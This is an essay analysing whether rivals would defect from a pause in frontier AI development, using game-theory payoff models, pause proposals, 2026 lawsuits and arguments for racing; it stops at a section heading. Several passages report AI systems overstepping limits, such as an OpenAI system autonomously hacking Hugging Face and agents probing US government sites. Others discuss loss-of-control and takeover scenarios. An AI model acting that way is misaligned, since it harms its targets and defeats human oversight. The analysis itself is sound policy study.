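# Would rivals defect from a pause in AI development? The objection, its soundness, and how the debate over it polarises

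## What a pause would involve, and what the defection objection claims

A pause in AI development is an agreed or imposed stop to training AI models more capable than the best existing ones. Campaigners have called for one since 2023. The most common objection, which has hardly changed since then, is that a rival country or company would carry on, openly or in secret, and gain an advantage. Game theorists use the term "defection" for carrying on while others hold back. The strength of the objection depends on what would stop, who would stop, and on what terms.

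### What stops and what carries on

Companies first train a large AI model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Then they run the finished model for customers. A pause in the usual sense would stop only the training of "frontier" models, the most capable ones at a given time. People would keep the chatbots and coding tools they already have. When OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September 2026, its chatbot ChatGPT and the service through which other firms use its models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

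The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by more than 31,000 people. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation spent on training as a proxy for power. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed more specific thresholds: more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or abilities that the model's makers expect to exceed GPT-4's. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans. Companies passed these thresholds long ago, so anyone proposing a pause in late 2026 has to set a new one.

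The main reason for wanting a pause is fear of losing control of AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that humanity could probably survive AI-driven propaganda and police states. They do not think it could recover from systems able to disempower it for good. Such systems might kill people to prevent them from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. A pause would give researchers more time to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and governments more time to write rules.

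Some of the fear is now less speculative. In July 2026 an OpenAI system, acting on its own, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was slowing its work because of that incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

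### Alone, on condition, or together

In a *unilateral* pause, one country or company stops development regardless of what its rivals do. A *conditional* pause is a promise to stop that takes effect only if named rivals stop too. A *mutual* pause binds all the leading parties at the same time under one agreement. *Pacing* means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

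These categories overlap in practice. OpenAI used the word "pacing" in its title, but the measures it described included a complete two-week stop to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. "Conditional" has a second meaning too. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which countries would pause once government safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Danger triggers that pause, whereas a conditional pause as defined above depends on what rivals do, a difference that matters a great deal when the worry is defection.

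### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 lawsuits

The Future of Life Institute wanted its six-month pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop quickly. It did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. To people who worried that other countries would catch up, the institute answered that six months was too short for that. Less than a week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, argued in *Time* magazine that the labs should "shut it all down", according to the question-and-answer page *Why don't we just not build AGI if it's so dangerous?*

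No pause followed. Six months later, the letter's organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from stopping. That September, eleven researchers and campaigners debated a pause online. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that none of them would defend what the letter actually asked for, though many had signed it. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. One participant, David Manheim, was struck by how misleading the terms were, and said that many opponents had been arguing against something supporters did not propose.

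In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have since signed it. In 2026 OpenAI itself halted training twice, in the summer after the Hugging Face attack and again in late September after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest rival, had both called for a slowdown.

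### Who asks for which version

The best-known advocates ask for a mutual pause or a conditional one. PauseAI describes its demand as a pause "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty", and says that China would have to sign. Yudkowsky wants major powers to declare that they are willing to halt, with enough of them doing so that no country loses by agreeing. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, wants company leaders to commit to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China to do the same, and then an international pause. He stresses that the United States would not stop alone at any point.

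Protesters have taken up the conditional version too. Stop The AI Race, a San Francisco campaign, marched in March 2026 on Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The campaign demands that the chief executive of every major lab publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab "credibly does the same". Sloan (2026) copied down this demand at a second march in July and quotes it in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, the organiser, Trazzi (2026), added China to those who would have to stop. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause.

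Drawing on several of these statements, Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and challenged critics to name someone who does, but as of December 2026 critics can name several people who do.

The plainest case is a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That goes beyond a pause on training, since the companies could not release what they had already built. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits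 Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No court had ruled on the case by mid-November. No Chinese developer is a defendant, and the published accounts of the suit do not describe the freeze as depending on what developers abroad do, because the plaintiffs argue from product safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes them as writing that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. By the same reasoning, a judge who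 orders a factory to stop poisoning a river does not first ask what factories in other countries are doing.

State governments have reasoned the same way. In September Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI, and only OpenAI, from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states sued the company, seeking among other things an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. The conditions in these requests concern safety, not rivals.

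Some pause campaigners have also asked for unilateral measures. PauseAI wrote in its 2024 proposal, "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States and California. The group adds that nobody will give up a competitive advantage for long unless others do the same, so it favours a pause that one country starts and others later join. Some campaigners defend a pause by the United States alone as worthwhile in itself, arguing that rivals who imitate American research would have less to imitate. Trazzi, who had marched for a conditional pause, later called on the mayor of San Francisco to enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. Even the 2023 letter would have bound fewer developers than its wording suggests. The institute said that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models, and OpenAI was then the clear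 leader. Even with full compliance, Chinese developers would have been free to close the gap.

Alexander is right about what the leading advocates ultimately want. But by late 2026, "almost nobody" was too strong as a claim about everyone trying to stop frontier development, and critics of a unilateral pause are no longer attacking a made-up position.

### The objection as an argument

In 2023 a Microsoft executive, whom Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes, did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had decided to. President Trump gave the same reason in September 2026, days after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. The United States would not be "putting on brakes", Trump told reporters, because "we're leading China by a lot". Written out in full, the argument runs:

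1. A rival will refuse to pause, or will agree and then cheat.
2. Nobody will catch the cheating and answer it in time.
3. The rival will gain an important lead.
4. That outcome is worse than the danger the pause averts.
5. So the country or company in question should not pause.

A "lead" here means the time a follower, at its present pace, would need to reach the leader's present capability. A critic of pausing does not have to be certain of any premise, because a modest chance of a very large loss could outweigh a small gain in safety.

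People who agree entirely about China can still disagree about pausing, because whether they accept the comparison in the fourth premise depends partly on how dangerous they think uncontrolled AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is slight will accept it at once, but someone who expects extinction may reject it even after granting everything about the rival's conduct, since a rival that builds an uncontrollable system has not won anything. The Future of Life Institute made that point in 2023. Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, argued that America would also have lost if AI threw it into disorder while a more cautious China stayed stable.

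### Four ways to defect

The simplest form of defection is *refusal*, where a country declines to join and openly continues its work. Participating countries can deny it advanced chips, but Alexander expected such a country's own chips to be good enough eventually, which would leave only diplomacy or coercion.

A *covert breach* is secret development by a party that has agreed to stop. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, described how an illegal lab in a country that has paused might train its models remotely on hardware in a country that has not. Belrose also expected legal labs to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building a model that stays under the parameter limit but uses its parameters more efficiently. This is closer to evasion than to cheating, but a rival would still gain from it.

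*Breakout* means openly leaving an agreement and racing ahead with resources built up while it held. Chips keep improving during a pause on training, so a party that leaves can start with a far larger training run than was possible when the pause began. A pretext for leaving would not be hard to find. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, asks in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) what would happen if one party believed the conditions for resuming had been met and the other did not.

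The last form, *gains outside the agreement*, requires no broken promise. If only the United States and China paused, investors could fund data centres elsewhere and researchers could move there. Ball asks whether Washington would then have to impose capital controls and revoke researchers' passports, as autocracies tend to do, or whether the agreement would have to cover every country able to host large data centres. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares chose the wider agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their book, would require members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent development in countries that don't join.

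### Which premises each version has to face

A rival that has promised nothing cannot cheat, so the objection to a unilateral pause depends only on how large a lead the rival would gain and how bad that would be. The objection fails if the pause is short enough. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West could stop for 1.9999 years and still arrive first. But nobody knows the size of the lead, or how close the danger is, with anything like that precision. By this reasoning, OpenAI's two-week stop risked little, and an open-ended court order against five American companies would risk far more.

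The same two premises apply to pacing in a weaker form. If the follower keeps moving at the leader's old speed, a leader that slows to half speed loses its advantage half as fast as one that stops.

If a rival refuses to join a conditional pause, the developer that offered it loses no ground, because its promise never takes effect. The danger is that a rival announces a halt but secretly keeps training, so that the condition appears to be met when it isn't. This is why the word "credibly" in the protesters' demand matters so much, and why a critic of a conditional pause has to defend the premise about detection, which hardly comes up in the unilateral case.

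A mutual pause has the same protection. "China would never agree" may be a good reason to expect the negotiations to fail, but it doesn't show that a successful agreement would do harm, because in a mutual pause China has agreed. To show harm, the critic has to argue that a party could cheat undetected long enough to gain an important lead, that it could break out of the pause faster than the others could restart, or that a country outside the agreement could reach the frontier while its members paused. Any of these may be true, but the Microsoft executive's remark, that China will not slow down merely because America does, supports none of them.

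Critics reasonably reply that campaigners cannot choose how much of their programme succeeds. People in San Francisco can march on OpenAI and sue it in a local court, but they have no such influence over a laboratory in Hangzhou. If a movement for a treaty produces American restraint and no treaty, the result is a unilateral pause, whatever its supporters intended, and the objection applies in its simplest form. Krueger's sequence guards against this by making every commitment before the international pause conditional, but the freeze that Public Citizen and its partners are asking for has no such safeguard.

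## When it is rational to race: the payoffs behind the objection

The defection objection assumes that falling behind a rival would be worse than the danger a pause averts. Game theory makes this comparison explicit by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff, and working out which choice does best against each choice the rival might make. Modellers mostly invent these numbers, but the numbers are still useful because they show which ranking of outcomes the objection depends on and how far an estimate has to move before the recommended choice changes.

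### The ranking that makes racing rational

Two countries, A and B, each choose to pause or to race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | R (both pause) | S (A pauses alone) |
| **A races** | T (A races alone) | P (both race) |

The defection objection assumes that T > R > P > S. A would most like to race alone (T), because it would then have the technology and B would not. A mutual pause (R) comes next, then a mutual race (P), and pausing while B races (S) comes last. A should then race whatever it expects B to do, because T beats R if B pauses and P beats S if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get P, although each prefers R. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't help, since even a country certain that its rival would pause would do better by racing.

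*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. If both think the benefit of being first exceeds the added risk, they tend to accelerate, and neither can slow down alone without losing out. If they think the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work. It therefore compares a careful race with a hasty one and has no outcome in which nobody builds AGI.

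### What the risk of losing control does to the ranking

The questionable part of the ranking is T > R, because a country that races alone may lose control of its own system.

If a catastrophe is worth 0 and a clean victory is worth 1, the value of racing alone, T, is one minus the chance that the lone racer loses control. If a mutual pause is worth 0.9, a little less than victory, then racing alone is the best outcome when the chance of losing control is below 10 percent, and a mutual pause is better when it is above. At 5 percent, for example, T is 0.95, and at 30 percent it is 0.7.

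Once R exceeds T, while P still exceeds S, the game is a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. The game has two equilibria, or outcomes where neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Either both sides pause or both race. Both prefer the outcome where they pause, and each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will.

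*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, derives a general formula for the flipping point. If W is the gain from winning and D the loss from doom, both measured relative to a mutual pause, racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, as in the numbers above. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The essay argues against a claim by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, that a mutual halt makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

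A reader's comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a winner might control the resources of a large part of the universe, which could outweigh the loss from extinction, and that an ageing leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The essay's author doubted that government leaders consider life extension in their decisions but conceded that the heads of AI companies might well do so. If they do, W is larger for them than for the public, and they will accept risks that the public would not.

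The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because R and T are both payoffs for cases in which the rival has paused. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, though it greatly affects how much trust a pause requires.

### How much trust a pause needs

Let q be the chance that B pauses. If A pauses, it expects qR + (1 − q)S. If A races, it expects qT + (1 − q)P. Pausing is at least as good when

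q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S),

which rearranges to

q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what A loses by pausing alone instead of joining the race. R − T is what it gains by pausing when B pauses too. If R = 0.9, T = 0.7, P = 0.5 and S = 0.4, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.1), or one third. A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above one third, even if it thinks B will probably race.

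Other payoffs lead to much less comfortable conclusions. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known early case against the arms-race picture in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace begins with an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs one unit and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. If building anything destroys everyone, nobody has a reason to build. Grace also considers a game between these two, where any building brings a 50 percent chance of doom. A lone builder then expects to lose one unit and the side that held back expects to lose ten, while if both build, each expects to lose six, so each side does best by doing whatever the other does.

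That is a stag hunt, as Grace wanted to show, but a demanding one. With R = 0, T = −1, P = −6 and S = −10, the formula requires 80 percent confidence that the rival will hold back, though Grace calls these parameters made up. The published models also differ widely in how much trust they require, as a comparison of Grace's game with *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows. That paper also describes a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma.

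| Game | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Grace, 50% chance of doom | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | 80% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

(The payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's own table match their description only if the column player's number comes first in each cell, so the last row reads them that way.)

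*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats an agreement as feasible, so far as game theory goes, whenever the race is a stag hunt. That conclusion is too quick, because even in a stag hunt a country may need to be very confident that its rival will pause before it is rational to pause itself. In the essay's own model, assume that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. A country facing a 12 percent chance of doom then needs to be about 81 percent sure that its rival will pause. If the chance of doom is 20 percent, it needs to be 44 percent sure, and if the chance is 30 percent, only 26 percent sure. But if the country thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as doom, the confidence it needs at a 20 percent chance of doom rises from 44 to 80 percent. The race is still a stag hunt, but such a government would want strong evidence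 that its rival would pause before it stopped.

### When pausing is best whatever the rival does

If S also exceeds P, A's decision no longer depends on whether it trusts B. In the worked example, if S rises from 0.4 to 0.55, A should pause even if it is sure that B will race. The case for a unilateral pause requires this ranking, or something close to it.

A country could gain by letting its rival race alone if a second racer makes disaster more likely, either because the two hurry each other or because either one's uncontrolled system could ruin both. It could also gain if safety research spreads. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of each side's safety work also helps the other. The opponent puts all its effort into capabilities. An unaligned system has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent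 chance of locking in a mediocre future. Moving from no safety effort to full effort cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. The best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, because that makes the likely winner half safe, which is worth more than a 50 percent chance of winning with no safety effort.

The result relies on the rival using the research. Grace reports that friends raise this objection and add that the rival's values are probably worse. Grace concludes only that whether to go faster or slower is "pretty non-obvious" and depends on where several estimates fall within their plausible ranges. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace still writes that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

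*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe must be for states to pause. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. The harm from a catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if this multiple is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, in which each state will pause only if its rival does.

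If winning is less decisive, so that the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state is well ahead, a different pattern can appear, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion: the leader prefers to pause, but the follower races because it sees its only chance to overtake. They think the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but is growing as governments take the danger more seriously.

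A pausing state in this model gives up speed but can still win by reaching superintelligence first, if it is far enough ahead or lucky. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to pacing than to a full stop. A state that stopped completely would have a lower S, so the thresholds for pausing alone are probably too low as a guide to unilateral pauses.

### Escaping a prisoner's dilemma by playing again

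Suppose the objector is right about the payoffs, and the chance of losing control is only 5 percent. Then T is 0.95, R is 0.9, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A conditional pause would still solve it if each side could perfectly check the other, because either both would stop or neither would, and R is better than P.

Checks are imperfect, and a rival may cheat for a while before anyone notices. What may hold it back is the prospect of losing the agreement. Let the two countries play the game over and over, each pausing until it detects a breach and racing for ever afterwards. Detection takes k periods. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one. If it keeps to the agreement, it receives R every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, it receives T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth

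(T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k) / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, or

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With P = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. If δ is 0.7, the left-hand side is about 0.118 after six periods and 0.082 after seven. Cooperation therefore holds with a delay of six periods but not seven.

Whether six periods is a long time depends on how long a period lasts, and the number of periods countries can tolerate depends on their patience and how tempting it is to defect. More patient countries, with δ at 0.9, could tolerate a delay of 20 periods. If a mutual pause were worth only 0.7 to them instead of 0.9, countries with δ at 0.7 could tolerate a delay of just one period. So people who expect a long pause to sacrifice a great deal, such as cures that go undiscovered, should also expect it to be fragile.

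The calculation assumes that the cheat's victim is still able to respond. Superintelligence might give its first owner a permanent advantage, and then the threat of future racing is empty. Let h be the chance that cheating brings a permanent win, worth T in every later period, before the other side reacts. The condition becomes

δ^k(1 − h) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If a permanent win is certain, the left-hand side is zero and no amount of patience preserves the agreement. With a delay of six periods, the agreement fails once h exceeds about 5 percent, but with a delay of three it can hold with h at about two thirds. Quick detection is therefore valuable even when the prize might be permanent, as long as it happens before the prize is won.

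*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a richer model, in which two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh say the results might also apply to the United States and China.

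Whether racing is an equilibrium depends on the size of the risk. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. At high risk, the reverse holds. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and a firm cannot reach the better one simply by slowing down. In one worked case, a leader that slows briefly against a rival that always races ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. That loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

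Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. If the risk is too low, an agreement to pace fails however short the delay. If the risk is high enough, the agreement survives however long the delay, because a firm would be too afraid of its own model to cheat. For risks in between, there is a maximum delay beyond which firms gain by cheating. The simple formula gives the same pattern, but here the shared danger partly replaces punishment as a deterrent.

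### Racing by degrees

A real developer can take a course between racing and stopping by cutting some tests and keeping others. The earliest well-known formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives teams that option.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

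Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both push safety down. A high µ, which means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, pushes it up.

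Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Setting µ at 1.5 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
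| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk in every column, and going from two teams to five raises it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

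That seems to count against the inspections on which a mutual pause would rely, but inspections would provide a different kind of information. Teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, so they cannot respond to what the others do. Inspectors under a treaty would report whether a rival had stopped, and the other side could respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of response in a model where a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only to a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

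Even there, when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster detection can prevent an early halt by tempting each to wait for its rival to stop first. If detection gets faster still, the early halt returns. A pause agreement would benefit from having both sides stop on the same day.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Grace's case against racing depends on invented payoffs. Katzke and Futerman try to base theirs on the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They argue that these people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

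The first danger of racing is war. Beijing would see a technology that could cancel China's nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence, and might attack American data centres before the project was finished. America could avoid that risk if China failed to see what was coming, but then there would be no race. America could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at such a scale. China might also hold off if it believed that it might win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. Spying makes the race even closer, because leaks from an American project help China keep up.

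Even if the United States avoids war, an AI system able to defeat another great power's military could also defeat the US military if it escaped control. An advantage that large probably requires capabilities to improve very quickly, which is when control would be hardest. If the system stayed under control, whoever ran it would have the same decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters, and could use it to end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

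Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that both states would rather hold back together, and that verification can be "far from perfect". They say that the trust required falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. The trust formula shows that this is not quite right, because a wide gap between R and P also occurs in a prisoner's dilemma. It matters instead whether R exceeds T, that is, whether a state would still decline to build superintelligence if it knew that nobody else was building it. Their arguments about losing control and about domestic tyranny directly support the view that it would. The argument about war does too, but only if the other side would notice a lone project in time to attack it.

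They also give an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about national survival takes the 10 percent risk. For the same government to hold back, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

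### The case for racing

Those who favour racing make two arguments that are hard to reconcile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently. The incentive to break out of a treaty and reach superintelligence first would then be too strong for any agreement to hold. In the terms used above, h is high and repeated play offers no protection. Ash made a related point about deterrence. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the campaigners' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that had held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with.

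The other argument does not depend on a decisive victory. In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite from indefinite races. A definite race has a finish line and an irreversible result, and there is no reward for being ahead before the end. An indefinite race has no finish line, so any lead can be reversed and each side's position matters at every moment. They compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which neither country could build a fleet that would end the race.

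Prasad and Welch think that even a temporary Chinese lead would be dangerous. If China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap in national income could grow exponentially, and in the Second World War industrial capacity eventually outweighed the Axis's early military skill. They also fear "temporal claustrophobia", the now-or-never feeling of leaders who expect their position to worsen. If Xi Jinping thought China was level with the United States but would not remain so, he might move against Taiwan while he could.

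Katzke and Futerman's critique hardly weakens this argument, which doesn't assume a decisive advantage. But agreements also hold up best in an indefinite race. If a country can recover from falling behind, it can retaliate against cheating, and the repeated-game result applies. The Taiwan argument is strong against a unilateral American pause, which would bring about the parity that Prasad and Welch fear, but much weaker against a mutual pause that roughly preserves the gap between the two countries. Prasad and Welch also make an exception, saying the United States should extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming".

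An advocate of racing can't comfortably argue at full strength both that the prize is decisive and that the danger of losing control is small. A more decisive prize weakens any treaty, but the system that wins it is also more dangerous. If the advantage comes gradually, the danger of losing control may be smaller, but a period of restraint also does less damage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing greatly increases catastrophic risk and that even victory may not bring complete domination.

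### The estimates on which they part

Most of this disagreement is about two numbers, the chance of losing control and the value of a world in which the rival wins and keeps control of its AI. Simple algebra shows how they trade off when the rival is certain to race, which is the case where a pause is hardest to justify.

Keep catastrophe at 0 and one's own clean victory at 1, and let v be the value of the rival's clean victory. If A stays out, B wins, with some chance of losing control. If A joins in, each is equally likely to win, but haste raises that chance. Suppose it is 10 percent when B races alone. S is then 0.9v, and P is the chance that control holds in a two-sided race, multiplied by (1 + v)/2. Staying out is better only if the two-sided race is riskier than the following:

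| Value of a rival's clean victory (v) | Risk in a two-sided race above which staying out is better |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 0 | never |

Grace belongs near the top of the table because she suspects that any humans who control a vast intelligence have a similar chance of making a good future, so a Chinese success would not be much worse than an American one. Someone who expects permanent subjection to the Chinese Communist Party belongs near the bottom, and for that person almost no level of danger justifies stopping alone. The last row is for the state that Katzke and Futerman describe, which seeks to survive and considers domination as bad as extinction. They can recommend restraint to such a state only as part of an agreement.

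The evidence on the chance of catastrophe is more opinion than measurement. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of its respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If catastrophe is much more than nine times as bad as winning is good, those figures make the race clearly a stag hunt. There is no comparable survey of specialists on the value of a rival's victory, and people tend to judge it according to their politics.

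Whether a country has reason to race depends on its own leaders' estimates of the risks and benefits, and the two sides may not share the same estimates. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives both sides the same payoffs. If Washington puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent and Beijing puts it at 2 percent, Washington faces the payoffs of a stag hunt, while Beijing may face those of a prisoner's dilemma. Beijing would then race even if it were sure that Washington had stopped, and Washington, knowing this, would have little reason to stop. Root (2026), in another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the players count existential and systemic risks that build up over time. For that to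 happen, each government has to count these risks and believe that the other does too.

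## How much a rival could gain while others hold back

A payoff table has a single value for pausing alone, but the actual loss depends on the size of the lead, how long the pause lasts and how fast the rival moves during it.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

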